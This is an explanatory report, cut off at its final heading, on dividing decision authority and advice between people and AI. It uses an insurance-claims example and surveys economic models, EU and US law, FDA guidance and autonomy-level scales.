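# Who decides and what the AI may recommend: setting authority between people and AI

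## Deciding and recommending are two separate settings

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help settle individual cases, such as loan applications, medical scans and insurance claims. They have to set whether a person or the AI makes each decision, and what the AI may advise when the person decides. Changing one of these settings does not change the other, but they are easy to treat as one because both look like questions about how far to trust the system.

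Suppose an insurer uses AI to read home repair claims, including the photographs and the builder's quote, and estimate whether the policy covers the damage. The insurer writes two rules. The first, "The AI may pay claims under £500", grants a decision right, which is the authority to settle a case. The settlement takes effect unless someone with higher authority reverses it. For example, the AI pays a £320 claim for a burst pipe without a claims handler opening the file. The second, "The AI may never recommend refusal", is a recommendation limit, which is a rule on what an AI may advise, how precisely, or in which cases. This rule gives the AI no power to settle claims, and the handler can still refuse any claim that reaches her.

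The insurer can adopt either rule without the other, which gives it four possible arrangements.

| | AI free to recommend anything | AI may never recommend refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every claim | The handler sees "pay" or "refuse" beside each claim and then settles it. | The handler sees "pay" or nothing. Every refusal starts from her own reading of the file. |
| The AI may pay claims under £500 | The AI pays the small claims it judges valid. All other claims go to the handler, marked "pay" or "refuse". | The AI pays the small claims it judges valid. All other claims go to the handler, marked "pay" or not marked at all. |

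Published scales of autonomy put more steps between the two rows, but two are enough to show the separation. In the bottom row, the recommendation limit matters only for claims that still reach a handler, because once the AI has paid a claim there is nobody left to advise. The £500 rule lets the AI pay claims but not refuse them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a framework for research that people and AI carry out together, treats authority as specific to each action, so a participant may hold the right to recommend, execute, approve or stop without holding the others. For example, an AI "critic" can identify a problem in a research project but has no authority to halt the work. The framework is conceptual and untested, though the distinction between these rights is a matter of definition.

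*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), an economics paper, builds the same separation into a formal model. In the model, an AI assigns each case a probability that the correct answer is "yes". For each probability, a designer chooses whether the system answers "no" by itself, answers "yes" by itself, or hands the case to a person along with some signal about what the AI found. The designer sets decision rights by choosing which cases the system answers, and sets the advice by choosing the signal. The paper also reports an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true or false. Four of the five policies it tested correspond to a table like the insurer's, with automation on or off and the AI's assessment either shown in full or withheld.

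*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) isolates the advice setting with a model in which the person always decides and the AI sometimes abstains, meaning that it gives no recommendation. The person first decides alone. If the AI abstains, that decision becomes final; if the AI contradicts it, the person chooses whether to accept the advice. Abstaining can still convey information. In the model, it amounts to endorsing the person's initial decision. At the insurer, a handler who sees "pay" on most files and a blank on one may take the blank as a hint to refuse.

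Real workplaces differ in the same way. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares workers in three fields. In healthcare, the AI flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, while clinicians made the final decision and remained accountable for it. In finance, the system made the consequential decision and staff had to explain it to customers. In management, the AI gave instructions that employees were supposed to follow. The finance arrangement is a warning for the insurer, because even if the AI has the right to decide a claim, the handler will still have to explain to the customer why a payment was so small.

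### Formal and real authority

A written rule shows who may decide, but not whose judgement determines the outcome. The standard terms for this distinction come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a paper on how firms delegate. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what gets decided.

Their model has a boss, the principal, and a subordinate, the agent, who must pick one project from several. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal learns this with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes. An uninformed principal who receives a proposal approves it, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. In that second situation, which arises with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, the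 agent has real authority although the principal never gave up the right to decide. If her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth on average a fraction α of that, her expected return is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of her effort.

Suppose, for example, that a handler studies one claim in five closely enough to form her own view, and the AI always has a recommendation. Then *E* is 0.2, *e* is 1, and the AI has real authority over 80% of the claims she signs. Suppose too that α is 0.9, so that following the AI yields nine tenths of what a well-informed handler would achieve. The insurer gets 0.2*B* + 0.8 × 0.9*B*, or 0.92*B*, before the cost of her time. Studying every file would add 0.08*B*. If the extra hours cost more than that, it is sensible for her to approve most recommendations without studying the file, and a rule that a person decides every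 claim changes little about who controls the outcome.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions under which real authority shifts to the subordinate, including overload, urgency and a boss who supervises many people. They also mention company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives and by then can do little except approve it. A handler who has two minutes for a claim and first sees it with the AI's recommendation attached is in much the same position.

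A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of whether a handler has real authority as well as formal authority. A handler who reads every file and finds the AI right has both, but her record of approvals may look identical to that of a colleague who reads nothing. They differ in what happens when the AI is wrong. Zheng and colleagues set out conditions for approval to be more than a formality: the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override the recommendation or pass the case upwards. These conditions apply equally to approving an AI agent's actions and approving claims.

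Part of the 1997 model does not apply well to software. One of its main arguments for delegation is that a subordinate works harder when the boss cannot overrule him. Software that processes claims does not perform worse because a claims handler might reverse its decision, but the human's effort can fall. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026), a working paper on the design of workplaces that use AI, describes an earlier model in which a firm may keep decisions with its staff even where the AI performs better, because staff who lose the decision have less reason to exercise judgement. The paper also applies Aghion and Tirole's two terms to AI, but it links the AI's superior information to formal authority and the worker's knowledge of context to real authority. This fits poorly with the original model, in which better information gives a subordinate real authority, whoever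 holds the formal right to decide. The working paper is more useful on the state of the research. Only 14 of the 120 papers in its systematic review dealt directly with who holds decision authority.

The gap between formal and real authority explains why neither of the insurer's settings can replace the other. Suppose the insurer wants no customer to lose a claim on a machine's judgement, so it lets only handlers refuse claims. If the AI can freely recommend refusal and the handler approves every recommendation, the handler has the formal right to decide, but the AI is effectively deciding. Now suppose the insurer relies only on limiting what the AI may recommend, and lets it settle small claims itself, including by refusing them. The limit doesn't prevent those refusals, because it applies only to recommendations.

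Control can also pass to whoever selects the options on display. Some evidence comes from Plott and Levine's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which began with a large flying club, to which they both belonged, that was about to vote on which aircraft to keep in its fleet. They reported that within a range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though nobody yet knew how wide that range was. They studied a voting committee, so the result does not transfer directly to one handler at a screen, but the route of influence is similar. In Co-Scientist, one of the research systems that Zheng and colleagues describe, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist chooses from that list which ones go on to experiments.

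Office procedure can also shift real authority without changing either setting. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends how to divide up work. In one version, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any override. The insurer would make a similar change if it required handlers to give a written reason each time they departed from the AI's recommendation. Handlers would still have the right to decide, and the AI could recommend the same things as before, but agreeing with it would now take less work than disagreeing.

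### Limits on advice, on action and on choice

Insurers tend to say they have "put limits on the AI" without saying what the limits restrict. Three different rules can apply to the same £900 claim for a fallen fence.

A rule that the AI may never recommend refusal restricts what the AI may say, but the handler can still refuse the claim. A rule that the AI may not pay claims of £500 or more restricts what the AI may do. It can recommend paying a £900 claim in full or paying nothing, but only the handler can release the money. A rule that handlers may settle a claim only at one of the amounts the AI displays restricts what the handler may choose. The options that remain open to a person after the AI has removed the others are called an action set. If the AI displays £700, £800 and £900, the handler holds the decision right over those three amounts but cannot refuse the claim.

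People can confuse limits on recommending with limits on deciding. A developer told that the AI must not recommend refusal might remove the "refuse" button from the screen whenever the AI favours payment. This restricts the staff, although the manager asked only for a restriction on the software. Conversely, a compliance officer who reads that the AI cannot refuse claims may conclude that no refusal originates with it, even though the rule covers only the final decision and the AI regularly recommends refusals.

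People may also hold the AI to different standards when it advises and when it decides. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes choosing an adviser to consult from authorising it to act, and cites earlier work suggesting that people are particularly reluctant to delegate morally significant decisions. A handler's willingness to read the AI's opinion on a doubtful claim is therefore poor evidence that she or the customer would accept the AI deciding it.

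### Confidence, calibration and working as a pair

Rules of both kinds often depend on how sure the AI is. An insurer might let the AI pay claims only when it is nearly certain, or have it abstain when it is in doubt. AI confidence means the probability the system attaches to an answer, such as 0.9 that the policy covers a claim. The system is calibrated if those probabilities match what happens, so that the policy covers 90% of the claims it marks 0.9. Agarwal and colleagues show that following a calibrated system's assessment *x* gives the right answer with a probability equal to the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. This probability is 90% at an assessment of 0.9, 80% at 0.2, and 50% at 0.5. "Confident" therefore means close to either 0 or 1, and an assessment of 0.05 is as useful as one of 0.95.

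Software can be well calibrated without distinguishing covered claims from uncovered ones. If the insurer's policies cover 85% of all claims, for example, software that marks every claim 0.85 is perfectly calibrated.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It differs from the calculated approval in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the principal has considered whether checking is worth the effort, although an observer can find it hard to tell the two apart. People can also rely too little on a machine. In the fact-checking experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, participants put in less effort when the AI was confident but still gave its assessment too little weight.

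Most of these arrangements are meant to achieve complementarity, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as the person and the AI together performing better than either alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which most studies did not find it. According to the paper's theorem, even if the person and the AI are well calibrated, meaning that each accurately estimates how often it is right, deciding when one should defer to the other requires knowing how their errors are related.

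Suppose an AI and a claims handler each get 80 of the same 100 claims right and are 80% sure every time, so both are calibrated. If they fail on the same 20 claims, they never disagree and the pair gets 80 right. If they fail on different claims, they agree correctly on 60 and disagree on 40. Each is right on half of those 40, and because both are equally sure, their confidence doesn't show whom to follow. Always siding with either one still gets 80 right. To do better, the insurer needs to know more, for example that the handler is better at judging storm damage and the AI at judging inflated quotes. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* points to one workable division of labour, in which one party's answer stands and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors.

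## What the law reserves for people and what it bars AI from recommending

The law partly settles both who decides and what an AI may recommend, so an organisation cannot choose freely among these arrangements. Some rules reserve a decision for a person or require that a person be able to reverse it. Others restrict what an AI may recommend, or in what form. An Illinois law on psychotherapy contains both kinds of rule. The first step is therefore to list the rules that cover the decision and note whether each one affects who decides, what the AI may recommend, or both. AI companies' usage policies can add limits by contract.

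The list needs dates because several of these rules have changed recently, and a compliance summary written in 2024 would be out of date on the three below. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new guidance on medical software on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. California's governor signed a law on AI in dismissals on 30 September 2026, but employers don't have to comply until July 2027. The best-known European rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), remains in force in the EU. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced it in the UK.

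### Automated decisions under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

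An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Suppose the home insurer also sells policies in Germany. Refusing a claim denies the customer money she believes her contract entitles her to, so the insurer would need one of the three grounds to let the AI refuse claims alone. A refusal signed by a handler who has read the AI's recommendation seems to fall outside Article 22, because a person took the decision. The word "solely" therefore gives organisations a reason to describe an automated decision as advice. The British replacement addresses this by making the test whether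 there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision.

### How a credit score became a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit information. It compares each consumer with people who have similar characteristics and gives her a score, such as the probability that she will repay a loan.

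A woman whom the Court calls OQ was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

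Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met. First, there must be a "decision", a word the GDPR does not define. Under the preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court read the term broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". Because the lender draws strongly on the score, the score significantly affects the applicant. SCHUFA had therefore made a decision about OQ by producing the score, even though another company refused the loan.

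The Court then considered what would follow if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. Article 22's safeguards would not cover the score, although it largely determined the outcome. OQ would also have nobody to ask for an explanation. People have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but SCHUFA could reply that it had not made one, and the lender generally would not know how the score worked. The Court therefore saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

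Under this reasoning, a company cannot avoid the rule by calling its decision a recommendation, at least when another company acts on the output. The test is how strongly the recipient relies on the output, which is close to asking who has real authority. Suppose the insurer buys a fraud score for each German claim, and its handlers refuse almost every claim that scores above 80. On the Court's reasoning, the company that sells the score has made a decision about the customer and would need one of the three grounds, even if its contract with the insurer describes the score as information and a handler signs every refusal.

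The law is less certain when the insurer runs the AI itself. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, and its point about missing information does not apply when one company holds both the model and the claim file. A customer could still argue that the AI's output is what affects her if nearly all refusals follow it. The insurer would be unwise to rely on a handler's signature to defeat that argument.

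The CJEU also set no figure for "strongly". It was enough that a low score led lenders to refuse credit in almost all cases, but a lender that departed from the score in a third of cases would be harder to judge. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, found the Court less clear than the Advocate General who had advised it on the case. It also noted that the finding of a "decision" depended heavily on the Wiesbaden court's account of lenders' practice. The Court did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German statute on scoring authorised SCHUFA's practice, and recorded that court's serious doubts.

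### Dismissals and denials of care in California

California's Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", limits how far employers may rely on automated decision systems when disciplining or dismissing employees. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely *solely* on such a system, and an employer that relies *primarily* on its output must have a person corroborate the decision. The Act's definition of a system includes software that only produces a score or recommendation to assist a person, so employers can't avoid the Act by calling the output advice.

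A warehouse's software might rank an employee near the bottom for productivity and recommend dismissal. If the warehouse relies primarily on that output, someone must check it against the underlying data or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the warehouse may not use it for the decision. If she corroborates it and the dismissal goes ahead, the warehouse must give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the software and that a person reviewed the result. He can then ask for a description of his data that the system used.

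Once a claimant shows that the employer used such a system, the Act also requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This gives employers a reason to record what the reviewer looked at. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although claimants can seek damages and legal fees.

The protection has two weaknesses. The Act does not define "primarily relies", as the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out, and it lets the reviewer corroborate the output using the same data that produced it. If the productivity figures don't account for two days when the employee's scanner was broken, a reviewer who only rereads those figures will confirm the mistake. The Act is also narrower than the bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025. According to the National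 Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would also have applied to hiring, promotions and job assignments.

An earlier California law, SB 1120, is stricter about who decides. Since January 2025 it has barred health plans and health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law appears to let software approve a request, much as the home insurer's AI may pay small claims but not refuse them. It also does not stop software from recommending a denial to the physician. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports another California measure,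 AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

### The power to override under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use, but it does not reserve any decision for a person. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring, recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not home repair claims.

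A lender could thus let its AI decide loan applications and still comply with Article 14 of the AI Act, provided that a suitable person could intervene. The lender would also have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which governs whether those decisions may be automated at all.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

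### How precisely software may advise a clinician

The FDA's guidance concerns the other setting. The agency regulates medical devices, a category that can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded software that supports clinical decisions, provided that it meets four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
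2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of the four is a device, and its developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The guidance therefore makes some kinds of recommendation slower and more expensive to bring to market, but it forbids none. It is also nonbinding, so a developer may take another approach that satisfies the statute.

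The third criterion limits how specific the software's advice may be. The FDA accepts a list of treatments, a ranked list, or a list of next steps to consider, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". For example, software that reads a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and offers a prioritised list of treatments meets the criterion. Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software that named a single treatment was a device. The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* quotes the wording, which covered any "single, specific, selected output or solution" given in place of a list. The law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports critics' objection that developers had to "engineer artificial choice" into their tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best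 course.

The January 2026 revision addresses that complaint without changing the rule. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency kept its interpretation of the statute and did not define how a developer should judge that a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". A developer who relies on the exception depends on a stated intention that the FDA could withdraw in a later revision.

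Small changes to a product can take it outside the exception. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives paired examples. Software can predict a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test and stay within the exception, but it becomes a regulated device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Software that matches patients with chronic low back pain to a single recommended course of care also stays within the exception, but not if the patients' back pain comes from an injury and they may need immediate treatment.

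In both pairs the urgent version fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations for the same reason. It says this bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

Keeping the decision with the clinician depends mostly on the fourth criterion, because a ranked list satisfies the third even if every clinician takes the first item, in which case it works much like a single recommendation. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data it relies on, and which of the patient's details were missing. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, however many options it offers.

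### An Illinois law on both settings

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, limits both what AI may decide and what it may recommend in a single clause. A licensed therapist may not allow AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, or to generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without her review and approval. The Act also bars AI from communicating therapeutically with clients and from detecting emotions or mental states.

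The ban on detecting emotions applies whether or not the AI gives advice. A therapist could not use software that labels a client "anxious" during a session, even if it recommended nothing and she ignored the label. SB 947 similarly bars an employer from using a system to infer an employee's protected status, whatever the employer then does with the result.

Therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, process bills, prepare therapy notes and analyse anonymised data on clients' progress, as long as they take full responsibility for the output. Before using AI on recorded or transcribed sessions, they must tell the client in writing what the tool is for and obtain consent, and a click on general terms of use does not count as consent. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not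 purport to offer therapy, so a chatbot's legal position may depend on how its developer presents it.

### Whether a required reviewer corrects anything

Most of these rules depend on a person who reviews what the AI produces. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this reliance is misplaced. He examined 41 policies and argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they often follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies help to legitimise flawed systems, because an agency that wants to adopt a questionable algorithm can point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the reviewer instead of on the agency or the vendor.

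A field experiment at a large German savings bank is relevant to the second objection. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) had a machine-learning model produce advice on investing in personal loans, then showed it to bankers, who had the final say. The bankers changed the type of advice without lowering its average quality. Customers in the bank's branches made initial investment choices with money from the researchers. The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive the AI's advice, the joint advice of banker and AI, or the same joint advice labelled as coming from a human alone.

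Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments. There was no significant difference between the "human" and joint labels, which suggests that customers were not responding to any supposed benefit from combining the two. A further online experiment pointed to emotional trust in the source as an explanation. The extra reliance left customers better off because the advice was good. Had it been poor, a banker's involvement could have made it more persuasive without making it better, which is the danger that Green describes. However, the participants were bank customers who were free to ignore the advice, and people subject to a government decision may react differently.

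The main reply to Green is that a law can demand more than a reviewer's presence. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The FDA's fourth criterion rules out situations where a clinician would not have time to think. SB 947 bars an employer from using an output that the reviewer finds misleading. Giving a handler two minutes per claim and no practical way to disagree would meet none of these standards.

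That reply is stronger against reviewers who merely sign than against reviewers who try to catch errors and fail. Training, time and authority let a reviewer correct an error, but she still has to notice it, and counting her overrides will not show how many errors she missed. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review before going ahead. The FDA takes a small step in this direction by noting that some developers may need usability testing to establish whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. SB 947 requires the employer to prove that a review took place, but not that its reviewers can tell a sound output from a faulty one.

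The table sets out what each rule demands as of October 2026.

| Rule | Who must decide | What the AI may say | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU, in force) | A person, unless contract, law or explicit consent permits automation | No limit on advice, but a score on which another company draws strongly can itself be a decision | For an automated decision, one of the three grounds plus safeguards, normally including human intervention and a chance to contest |
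| SB 1120 (California, in force) | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional, for denials, delays and changes of care on grounds of medical necessity | It may advise the professional, including in favour of denial | The professional considers the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
| SB 947 (California, from 1 July 2027) | The employer, never relying solely on the system | It may recommend discipline or dismissal but may not infer protected status | Where the employer relies primarily on the output, a person corroborates it and the employee receives written notice |
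| AI Act Article 14 (EU, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | No decision reserved, but a person must be able to override the system | No limit on advice | The design lets people understand, disregard, reverse and stop the system |
| FDA guidance (US, nonbinding, current version from 29 January 2026) | The health professional | A list or ranked list of options, or a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate | The professional has the time and information to review the basis independently; otherwise the developer must meet the device rules |
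| Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (Illinois, in force) | A licensed professional | Nothing therapeutic directly to clients, and no recommendation or treatment plan without the professional's approval | The professional reviews and approves the output, takes responsibility for it, and obtains written consent before using AI on recorded sessions |

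## Setting an autonomy level for each decision

Where the law leaves the choice open, an organisation still has to decide how much the AI may do without a person's involvement. It usually does this by setting an autonomy level, which is a step on a scale. Researchers have published several such scales, and the same number can mean different things on each, so a policy that specifies only "level 3" is ambiguous. On the best-known older scale, level 3 means that a computer shows a person a short list of options, while on a scale from 2025 it means that an AI agent plans and does most of the work itself.

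### Ten levels on one line

The older scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Most people now quote the wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column below shows what each step changes.

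| Level | What the computer does | What changes at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing yet: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Who carries out the decision |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The decision right |
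| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The chance to veto |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks | Reporting |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Reporting |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Any say the person had left |

The decision right moves from the person to the computer at level 6, where the computer's choice takes effect unless she steps in. At level 5, nothing happens until she agrees. Levels 2 to 4 don't change her authority, only which options she sees. For the £900 fence claim, the home insurer's handler might see every amount the policy allows at level 2, three amounts at level 3 and only £800 at level 4.

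A single scale for advice and authority leaves out information the insurer needs. It shows how many options the computer presents, but cannot express a rule about which recommendations the AI may make, such as "never recommend refusal". Level 3 also does not specify whether the handler may choose an amount outside the short list. If she may not, part of her authority to decide has passed to the computer, even though the computer acts only at higher levels.

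The single line also makes "lower the level" an ambiguous instruction. Suppose a manager worries that handlers follow the AI too readily and moves them from level 5 to level 4. Each handler now releases the payment herself, but she sees the same single suggestion as before, so the AI's real authority may not change. If the manager wants handlers to form their own view, he would have to change the advice they see.

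### A level for each part of the work

Parasuraman and colleagues addressed part of this problem by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer sets a level for each function separately. The insurer's software might, without asking anyone, collect the policy, photographs and weather records and estimate the probability of cover. It could then offer the handler three amounts and release the money as soon as she picks one. No single level on the ten-level scale describes this arrangement, because the software acts on its own in three functions but has little autonomy in choosing the amount.

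The third function includes both suggesting an amount and deciding on one, so the insurer has to record its limits on recommendations separately.

An early experiment suggests that it matters which functions a computer takes over, as well as how much it does overall. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) had 30 people carry out a simulated control task and varied whether the person, the computer or both generated the options, selected one and implemented it. Performance improved most when the computer did the implementing, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been implementing the decisions themselves recovered less well. Letting the computer select the option reduced workload but improved performance only slightly. The sizes of these effects don't transfer from a laboratory simulation to an insurance office,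 but the result about failures is still a reason to ask, before automating implementation, who would notice a fault and still know how to do the work.

### Five roles for the user

Newer scales deal with AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. It illustrates them with one agent, using the same model and tools at every level, and one request from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

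| Level | User's role | How the work on the report goes | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a page on request. | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves the action |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over. | Either side can hand over control, and both see the progress |
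| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to explore further. | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and asks for a login or for confirmation of the report's format. | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log. | An emergency off switch |

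At level 3, the agent acts and the person advises, which reverses their usual roles. The person can ask for changes but may have no way to take over the work.

Feng and colleagues use "approver" for the person overseeing a level 4 agent, which contacts them only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. In ordinary speech, the word can also suggest someone who must approve every action, a tighter form of control that the paper puts at level 1. A company policy that says "human approval required" could mean either. At level 4, much depends on which actions count as consequential, and the paper lists how an agent could reliably identify them as an open problem. A company can avoid part of that problem by listing those actions itself.

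### The level is a choice

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer *designs* an agent to operate without user involvement. A very capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a simple program that runs calculations unattended all day has high autonomy.

Other researchers use "autonomy" to mean an ability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, describes it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Both meanings are legitimate, but an organisation that confuses them lets its software supplier set its policy, because the AI would gain authority with each better model without anyone deciding to grant it.

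Feng and colleagues propose a test that measures something closer to an agent's ability than to its design. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and the tester then adds help in rounds until the agent reaches a chosen score. The least help the agent needs to reach that score determines its autonomy level. An agent that passed without help would count as level 5 even if its developer had built it to ask permission at every step.

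In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate an AI system's capability and its permission on separate scales. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote the framework for its internal reviews. The capability scale runs from C1, a model that recognises patterns when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5, with nicknames for what the person does: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest permission they may consider. They then choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the project needs a redesign.

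ExxonMobil runs two systems one level below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan a repair from start to finish, which makes it C4, but the company holds it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions. The company does this because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company holds it at A2, where it may only advise, because a wrong decision on equipment is hard to reverse once it is down a well.

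The argument for the second restriction has a weak point. Zheng, Dong and colleagues write that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, but also that nobody can verify this system's outputs against an independent record. An engineer therefore has to rely on her judgement alone to catch a mistake. Limiting the AI to advice leaves her the right to decide, but doesn't guarantee that she will decide well.

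It is also questionable whether capability should set a ceiling on permission. The ExxonMobil framework limits a system at C2 to A2 at most, but Feng and colleagues hold that a fairly limited agent may act alone on simple, well-defined tasks. An ordinary spam filter, for example, does little besides recognise patterns, which would seem to put it at C1, yet companies let it divert messages without asking anyone. Zheng, Dong and colleagues themselves allow that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with their ceiling. A better test is whether the system is reliable enough at the particular action, whatever its other capabilities.

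### Reach and reversibility

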